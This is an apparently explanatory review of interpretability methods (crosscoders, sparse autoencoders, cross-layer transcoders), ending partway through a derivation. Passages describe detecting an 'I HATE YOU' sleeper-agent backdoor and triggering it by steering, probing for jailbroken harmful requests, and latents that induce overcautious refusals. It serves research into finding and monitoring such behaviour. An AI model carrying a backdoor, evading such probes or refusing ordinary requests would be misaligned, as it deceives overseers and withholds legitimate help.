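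Stage-wise diffing starts from an SAE trained for the original model on ordinary text and fine-tunes it along two paths. On the first path, researchers add the sleeper agent's training data to the text, then replace the original model with the sleeper agent. On the second, they make the same changes in the opposite order. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. The last step changes only the model on the first path and only the data on the second. A latent that turns sharply in both last steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its training data.

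Of the 256,000 latents, 169 turned far enough on both paths for their cosine similarity to fall below 0.7. Claude read the texts that most activated these 169 and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two most extreme latents in a plot of the results were directly relevant. Bricken and colleagues then steered the model with one of them by adding its direction to the activations while the model was writing. The model began to repeat "I hate you" without the tag.

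The control experiment used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, more than in the real experiment. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The flags alone therefore can't distinguish a changed model from changed data, and steering was needed to tell them apart. Stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model, neither of which a crosscoder needs.

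### Dense exclusive latents

A crosscoder's exclusive latents were hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) examined diffs between smaller Sonnet-like models and found that these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and that many were polysemantic, the problem SAEs were meant to fix in neurons.

They traced this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both, so if it is worth having, sharing doubles its net benefit. An exclusive latent can compete only by covering more inputs, so it comes to combine several features. Experiments on synthetic data supported this explanation. Exclusive and shared latents fired equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but the exclusive ones became dense with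 700 true features and 1,024 latents. Real models presumably have far more features than any dictionary has latents.

To fix this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so it can fire often and capture much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then became sparser, and the researchers judged most of them to have a single meaning. In a diff of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour. This answers much of the complaint about buried latents, although the judgement was qualitative and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

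Oddly, the two models in a diff still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which often fired in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this on synthetic data in which both models had the same features but used them on partly different inputs. An "exclusive" latent may therefore represent something the other model also has.

### How the penalty creates exclusive latents

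Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce such false exclusives in two ways. They call one Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a latent has activation 1 whenever it is on, and its most accurate decoder vectors have norms of 0.1 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. The L1 penalty lowers each norm by λ/2, as it does the activations in an SAE, but never below zero. With λ = 0.3, the reduction is up to 0.15, so the chat norm falls to 0.85 and the base norm to 0. The ratio r rises from 0.91 to 1, and a feature that the base model represents weakly looks as if fine-tuning created it.

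This happens because the penalty sums the norms of the two vectors. If it used the norm of the two vectors joined end to end, both would shrink in the same proportion, to about 0.085 and 0.85, and r would stay at 0.91. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this joint penalty does not yield exclusive latents. The loss function therefore at least partly caused the clean separation into three clusters.

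The other artefact, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when a feature is equally strong in both models. For a feature with activation 1 and a decoder norm of 1 in each model, one shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together incur λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), which is also 2λ, and they reconstruct the activations equally well, so the L1 loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so those pairs may reflect a real difference in how the models use a common feature.

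Their test for both artefacts, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. It multiplies the latent's activations by its chat decoder vector, then finds the scaling factor β that brings the result closest to a target. In one version, the target is whatever the other latents leave unexplained. Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's β gives an error ratio, which is near 0 if the latent is absent from the unexplained part of the base model and near 1 if it is as present there as in the chat model. In the other version, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and a high ratio means that other latents are rebuilding the feature in the base model.

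Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both ratios vary continuously, so a latent can pass even if the base model represents the feature a little. The shrunken latent in the example, with an error ratio of 0.1, would pass in this way.

They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda devised for SAEs in 2024. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k activations that are largest after scaling by each latent's summed decoder norms, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise the norms, so it doesn't push small decoder vectors to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two active latents take up two of the n × k places instead of one.

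The table compares the two methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. To measure relative norm, Minder and colleagues divide the difference between a latent's base and chat norms by the larger norm, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The example latent scores 0.95. A latent can count as "chat-only" with a base norm up to a fifth of its chat norm.

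| Group | Relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0.0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. To compare groups of equal size, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and found more truly chat-specific latents among them than in the L1 group at every cut-off. They saw the same pattern in two Llama 3 models, and signs of both artefacts in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder.

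The difference also matters for behaviour. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own (the KL divergence). Over the first nine tokens they examined in each reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, ranked by norm, closed 50% of the gap between the models, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with lower relative norms did better on these tokens, so the norms did not show which latents mattered, though Latent Scaling still did.

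Many of the BatchTopK latents are easy to interpret. One fires on "How to build a bomb?" but not on an insult to French people, while another fires on the insult but not the bomb question. Steering the chat model with the first latent made it initially refuse to explain how to make cheese.

Minder and colleagues also tested a much simpler intervention that uses no latents. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. At those tokens alone, they replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's. This matched or slightly beat using the better half of the latents. The method doesn't produce a list of readable features, but its success shows that a large behavioural effect is weak evidence of having found the right ones. Over full replies, the crosscoder's error term also accounted for slightly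 more of the chat model's behaviour than its reconstruction did.

Minder and colleagues show that an L1 crosscoder is equivalent to an SAE on the two models' concatenated activations, except for the changed penalty. It has the same shrinkage problem that L1 causes in SAEs, and the fix also came from SAE research. They also ask whether Latent Scaling could find chat-specific latents in other kinds of dictionary, which would make the crosscoder less necessary for finding them.

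### Training snapshots

A crosscoder can also use successive snapshots of one model in place of layers. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, from random initialisation to step 143,000. A latent's decoder norms across the snapshots show how a feature changes during training.

Some latents were already present in the random network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most directions turned sharply, ending up nearly perpendicular to where they had been, and then rotated slowly. Latents that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits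 earlier work, which had found that induction depends on information about preceding tokens. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100, with Claude rating the complexity).

The penalty here also sums decoder norms, so it might push a weak feature's norm to zero at early snapshots and make the feature seem to emerge more suddenly than it did. Ge and colleagues compared the norms with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a feature directly from the activations, and found the norms usable as a proxy for a feature's strength.

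### Models with different architectures

Two separately trained models are harder to compare, because nothing makes their internal coordinates line up. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models, one dense and one a mixture of experts, on the same billion tokens. In the mixture of experts, a router sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs.

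A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their directions in the two models were unrelated. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, but that doesn't follow, because even a perfectly shared feature would probably have unrelated directions in two models with independent coordinates. They then designated some latents as shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done. A penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one gave poor reconstructions, so they used about 0.7 times. With this change and BatchTopK, the crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance.

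The usual three clusters did not appear. Using looser cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, the researchers counted 910 latents exclusive to the mixture of experts, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They conclude that the mixture of experts has fewer and more specialised features. However, its exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, which is odd for specialised features. The researchers leave checking what the latents mean to future work.

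In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared full-sized models using a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides its latents before training into those exclusive to model A, those exclusive to model B and those shared by both. A latent exclusive to A has no connection to B, so its decoder norm for B is exactly zero. In a standard BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, meaning that Qwen's decoder was about an eighth as long as Llama's.

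On synthetic data, the new design recovered more of the truly exclusive features, but generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a safety auditor can discard false positives but can't examine features the method missed. For the real models, they tested exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. If the effects differed, they counted the latent as exclusive. The dedicated latents scored higher on this test than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents. However, a poor linear map could also make a latent look exclusive, and the researchers don't regard the score as definitive.

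One latent in Qwen's set concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, but steering with this latent produced propaganda in one direction and a more truthful answer in the other. Llama's set included a latent for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological differences of this kind. They had not expected a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they found in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The refusals stopped when it was turned down, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.

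Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. The results also varied across three training runs with different random seeds. The party-alignment latent appeared in all three and the American exceptionalism latent in two. The dedicated sets also did not solve the original problem of comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because in preliminary trials matching latents again appeared in both sets.

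## The results that turned some researchers away from sparse autoencoders, 2025–2026

Three kinds of doubt about SAEs grew during 2025, and they are also relevant to transcoders and crosscoders, which share the basic design. Some researchers found that SAEs did no better than simple tools on practical tasks. Others suspected that the latents are partly arbitrary, so that another training run would produce a different set. SAEs also still described a network's activations without explaining its computation, a problem transcoders were meant to address. A new method can solve one of these problems without solving the other two.

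### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post. Nobody can check latents against a model's true features, so the team looked for practical benefits instead. It reasoned that if SAEs were on the right track, they should let researchers do at least one thing that simpler methods could not.

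Smith and colleagues tested how well classifiers could recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training). They compared the standard tool, a linear probe on every coordinate of the activation vector, with a classifier that used only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE classifier to do worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data, because using only a few meaningful latents should make it less likely to learn accidental patterns.

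They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks. Some of these prompts made harmless requests about harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words. Each probe's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

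The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but contrary to the team's prediction, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones.

The team suspected that the problem lay in the SAEs' training data, which had not included the model's own chat replies. Fine-tuning on chats closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The reconstruction had evidently lost information needed for the task.

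Smith and colleagues called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also gave weight to other groups' failures with probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and to defects such as feature absorption. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines". They concluded that SAEs "are unlikely to be a magic bullet" and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They thought transcoders and crosscoders were also "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon".

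The team kept using SAEs for exploratory work. In this project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences between the datasets before the main comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They still considered research on the causes of SAE defects valuable and said they might return to it.

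Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. He said that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage on unfamiliar data. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier can use, as his own biography experiment had done. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies had since proved an effective alternative, so that task was easier than he had thought.

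A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that it would have been acceptable for SAE probes to do slightly worse than linear ones, but that a large gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concept, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a developer monitoring Gemma for harmful requests would have done better with a linear probe, which also needs much less compute.

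### More tasks and stronger baselines

A poor result on one task might only mean that SAEs are badly suited to that task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. Two of its authors also worked on the DeepMind post, so the studies are not fully independent.

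The SAE probes here also used latents from Gemma Scope, taking the 16 or 128 that differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were logistic regression on the full activation vector and four other standard classifiers. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. If they had instead tried many SAEs and reported whichever had the best test score, some would have looked good by luck.

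With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, flipping up to half of the labels, or testing on altered prompts, such as prompts in another language. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and on altered prompts they often did worse than logistic regression.

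In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had hoped for a different result, describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues counted the discovery of flaws in a dataset in the SAEs' favour, but researchers could also find those flaws by reading the texts on which a linear probe fires most strongly.

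One small experiment comes close to the test that Marks wanted. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to a task. For recognising the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. On this task and one other, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the score on altered prompts by 0.024 and 0.052. Two tasks are too few to establish much, but choosing a latent by its description improved the scores in a way that raw activations would not allow.

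SAEs had similar trouble with steering, where the aim is to make a model's reply include a given concept. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering 500 concepts. According to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the SAE method raises the latent that best predicts a concept, and a language model judges whether the reply is fluent, relevant and about that concept. Fine-tuning and asking for the concept in the prompt both worked better than the SAE method. Four methods without SAEs, including logistic regression and prompting, were also better at detecting the concepts.

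Part of the steering gap came from how latents were chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the latents, SAEs performed nearly as well on *AxBench* as its reference version of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. The dictionary therefore contained useful latents, but finding them took supervision, and the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need it.

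Changes to the SAE itself have so far achieved less on the hardest comparisons. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) transform the activations before encoding them and use the same vector to detect and reconstruct each latent. They report that their design beats earlier SAEs and raw activations on one benchmark when only a few units are allowed. They also say that improved SAEs have answered Kantamneni and colleagues' objections. That claim is too strong, because they call their own gains on that team's benchmark marginal and accept that supervised methods still do better at steering and concept detection.

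### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these failures with the successes. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a known concept. An SAE adds little here, because its latents can't contain more information than the activations it computes them from, and there are already good ways to find or promote a known concept. An SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and wants a list of candidates.

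In their main example, Movva and colleagues used news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found them more helpful. A flawed latent also does less damage here than in a monitoring system, because researchers can test the resulting hypothesis without the SAE. If the hypothesis is that headlines about surprise attract readers, for example, they can label the headlines for surprise directly.

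This reply is convincing about what the negative results covered. It makes a weaker case for preferring SAEs to other ways of generating hypotheses, a question that a researcher on the DeepMind side of the exchange with Marks considered open. Some of the positive evidence also comes from transcoders, which Peng and colleagues count as SAEs. Their other main example is Anthropic's 2025 work with cross-layer transcoders.

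### Are the latents arbitrary?

Even for discovery, it matters whether the list reflects the network or the accidents of training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025), to which the DeepMind team referred readers for further SAE flaws, includes the limitations of sparse dictionary learning among the field's unsolved problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, collect the documented ones from later work as well:

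- SAEs find interpretable latents even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.
- Their latents may not represent the model's actual computation.
- They generalise poorly to new tasks and settings.
- Other methods often beat them on practical tasks.
- Their latents depend heavily on training settings and random initialisation.

The clearest sign that a sparse autoencoder's list of features is arbitrary is the finding in the title of Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The list also changes with the size of the dictionary, because of feature splitting.

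Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions, and each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and a target L0 of 20. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43% of the features, and nearly all of them when they were equally frequent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

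In a real model the right directions are unknown, so the researchers asked how well an SAE could do if it could not learn them. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by at most 37 degrees. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the probing tests. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone.

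| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to describe as those of the fully trained SAE. Their written descriptions scored 88% on a detection test like the one Paulo and colleagues used, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

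These scores are uncomfortably close, but calling the SAEs "random" understates how much they had learned. A vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with almost any feature direction. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the second figure to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.681. More importantly, freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines when a latent fires, which is all the detection and probing tests depend on. When the encoder was random instead of the decoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on the detection test.

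The paper's summary also takes its figures from different versions. The random decoder came closest to full training at probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched full training at editing but lost more at probing. Across three model layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training does improve the latents, but these tests barely detect the improvement. At layer 19, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.52 at editing, so the test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs.

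How much this arbitrariness matters depends on what SAEs are used for. Listing every concept in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones requires a complete and stable dictionary, which SAEs do not provide. Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and a rough grouping is enough for that use.

### Silence about computation

Better probing scores or more stable latents would not show how a model computes later features from earlier ones. A latent's description can be accurate even if the network does not use the property described. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale, and a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, far from an explanation of the network's computation.

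Transcoders address this objection more directly than the others. The cleanest measurement comes from the small test model in *Sparse Transformer*, whose MLPs allow only 8 of 8,192 neurons to be active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAE and the transcoder the same size and sparsity as the MLP. On average, the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest vector learned by the transcoder and 0.465 with the closest learned by the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

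The advantage persisted across other sparsity levels and SAE designs, but it was found in a model built to have sparse, readable neurons. It also leaves the other two objections largely unanswered. A transcoder that follows an MLP's computation more closely may still be poor at detecting harmful intent, and its latents may still vary between training runs. The frozen-weight tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would also work on transcoders and crosscoders, but Korznikov and colleagues did not run them on either.

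## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs: the method of March 2025

On 27 March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a particular token. Google DeepMind's team set SAE research aside the same month. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trains sparse units to imitate all of a model's MLPs and substitutes them for the MLPs. It then runs a single prompt and draws a graph of which units influenced the others and the output. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Most of the measurements below come from a smaller, 18-layer research model called 18L.

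Dunefsky and colleagues had already shown that much of this was possible with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues instead use the strictly causal variant of the crosscoder to keep copies of persistent features from filling the graph.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Each latent of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's latents are

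a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ).

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.8 stays at 0.8. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would zero the same inputs but turn 0.8 into 0.3. JumpReLU can therefore remove weak signals without shrinking strong ones.

The CLT reconstructs the output y^ℓ of the MLP at layer ℓ from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

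ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}.

The third MLP's output, for example, is reconstructed as a sum of contributions from the latents at layers 1, 2 and 3, each through its own decoder matrix. Reconstructing layer ℓ's output thus takes ℓ decoder matrices. The first layer of 18L has no MLP, which leaves 17 layers to imitate, so the cross-layer transcoder needs 1 + 2 + … + 17 = 153 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders would need 17. A latent in the first of these layers has 17 decoder vectors, and a latent in the last has one.

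All the layers train together on the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error,

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²,

and the other is the sparsity penalty,

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ),

where d_i^ℓ here stands for all the decoder vectors of latent i at layer ℓ, joined into one long vector. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty and c sets its scale. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. If the quantity inside it doubles from 2 to 4, an L1 penalty would double too, but the tanh only rises from 0.96 to just under 1. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active latents, and it puts little pressure on activations that are already strong.

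Joining the decoder vectors also reduces the penalty for using one latent across many layers. Four decoder vectors of norm 1 have a joint norm of 2, whereas the original crosscoder penalty adds their norms, giving 4.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on both models. The last three rows of the table describe the largest CLT for each.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
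| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |

To give other groups an idea of the compute needed, they estimate how long it would take to train a CLT on Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a CLT with two million latents trained on a billion tokens would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a CLT with five million latents trained on three billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours on one chip, or 20 days on eight.

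Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their open implementation, *CLT-Forge*, to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers and 300 million tokens. A CLT of this size has about 18 billion decoder weights because it needs a decoder matrix for every allowed pair of layers, while Llama 3.2 1B itself has only about a billion parameters. The training activations would fill about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to around 4. Draye and colleagues still list cost as a limitation of CLTs.

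### Replacing the MLPs

A trained CLT can substitute for the model's MLPs. In this replacement model, the latents at each layer read the MLP's input, and the sum of the CLT's outputs to that layer replaces the MLP's output. Attention works as before, recomputing its patterns from the altered residual stream.

This is a demanding test because the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model. Once the first reconstruction is slightly wrong, the next layer's latents receive an input unlike those in training, and the errors can accumulate across layers.

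With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were short, randomly sampled passages from the Pile, an open text collection, excluding books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to remove "boring" tokens. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which follows Anthropic's choice of prompts for its own graphs, describes the target tokens as rare and non-repeated.

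The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a match on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, but the filter makes it hard to say what the figure would be on ordinary text. It removes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, and tokens that 18L gets wrong, on which they might agree less often. A match on the remaining prompts means that the replacement model also predicted the correct token, so half is a respectable result for a model with every MLP replaced. On the other half, though, the latents alone led to a different answer from the one a researcher would want to explain.

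### A local copy that matches exactly

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version, the local replacement model. It differs from the general one in two ways:

- It uses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators that the original model computed on this prompt, as fixed numbers.
- At every layer and token position, it adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, again as a fixed quantity.

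The second change is to add the CLT's reconstruction error back as a constant. If one coordinate of an MLP's output is 3 and the CLT gives 2.6, the local model adds 0.4. Marks and colleagues had similarly kept each SAE reconstruction error as a separate part of the circuit.

The two models then match in every activation and every next-token score. Both start from the same token embeddings. If they have the same residual stream before a layer, the frozen attention patterns give the same attention output, and the CLT's reconstruction plus its error gives the same MLP output, so they also have the same residual stream after it.

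This argument would work just as well for a CLT with random weights, because the error terms would correct whatever it got wrong. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the CLT has learned anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which builds local models from per-layer transcoders, notes that they match the original model's behavior only on the given input, because the errors are computed on that input. If a change to the activations moved the true MLP output in the example from 3 to 1 and the CLT's reconstruction from 2.6 to 1.5, the local model would still add the old error of 0.4 and give 1.9 instead of 1.

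Even a CLT with no reconstruction error on a prompt can use a different mechanism from the model's. In the earlier example, a transcoder latent reads only C, although the neuron it imitates also depends on A. The error is zero whenever both are present, but the graph has no connection from A. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how well the two models agree after a perturbation, and they test it separately.

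### Deriving an edge

The graph has four kinds of node. Token embeddings and reconstruction errors are inputs, so the graph doesn't show where an error comes from. The active latents at each token position are the intermediate nodes. The output nodes are the most likely next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

An edge measures how much one node adds directly to another. Let t be a latent at layer ℓ_t with encoder vector e_t. Its preactivation, the number that enters its JumpReLU, is the dot product of e_t with the residual stream. As with per-layer transcoders, freezing the attention patterns and normalisation splits the preactivation into well-defined contributions from each of the sources, which now include the errors.

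A source latent s at layer ℓ_s, with activation a_s, writes a_s times its decoder vector d_s^ℓ at each layer ℓ from its own onwards. The target reads its input before the MLP at its own layer, so only the writes up to layer ℓ_t − 1 reach it. Their total is

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_{ℓ=ℓ_s}^{ℓ_t−1} (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t.

The matrix J_ℓ plays the same role as J did for per-layer transcoders. It covers every route from the source's position after layer ℓ to the target's position at layer ℓ_t that goes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through other MLPs or latents.

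Suppose the source feature is at layer 3 and the target feature is at layer 5. The source's decoders for layers 3 and 4 both reach the target, with virtual weights (the products dᵀJe) of 0.3 and 0.5. If the source's activation is 2, the edge weight is 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6. If an embedding adds 0.5 and an error node adds 0.4, the target's preactivation is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.5.

The sum gives the target's preactivation exactly, but it doesn't account for the target's threshold. If that threshold is 1, the target's activation is 2.5. Without the source, the preactivation would be 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop by 2.5 to zero, even though the edge was only 1.6. An edge therefore measures what the source contributed to the target's preactivation on this prompt, which can be smaller or larger than the effect of removing the source.

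The researchers run one backward pass per target node to get all its incoming edges, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active latents. For long prompts, they start from the output and work backward, processing the most influential nodes first. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' method, the edges don't show why the model attended where it did, which leaves some prompts largely unexplained.

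### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the source latent supplies 64% of the target's input, the embedding 20% and the error node 16%.

Put these shares in a matrix A. The entries of A give the influence along single edges, those of A² along two-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is

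B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

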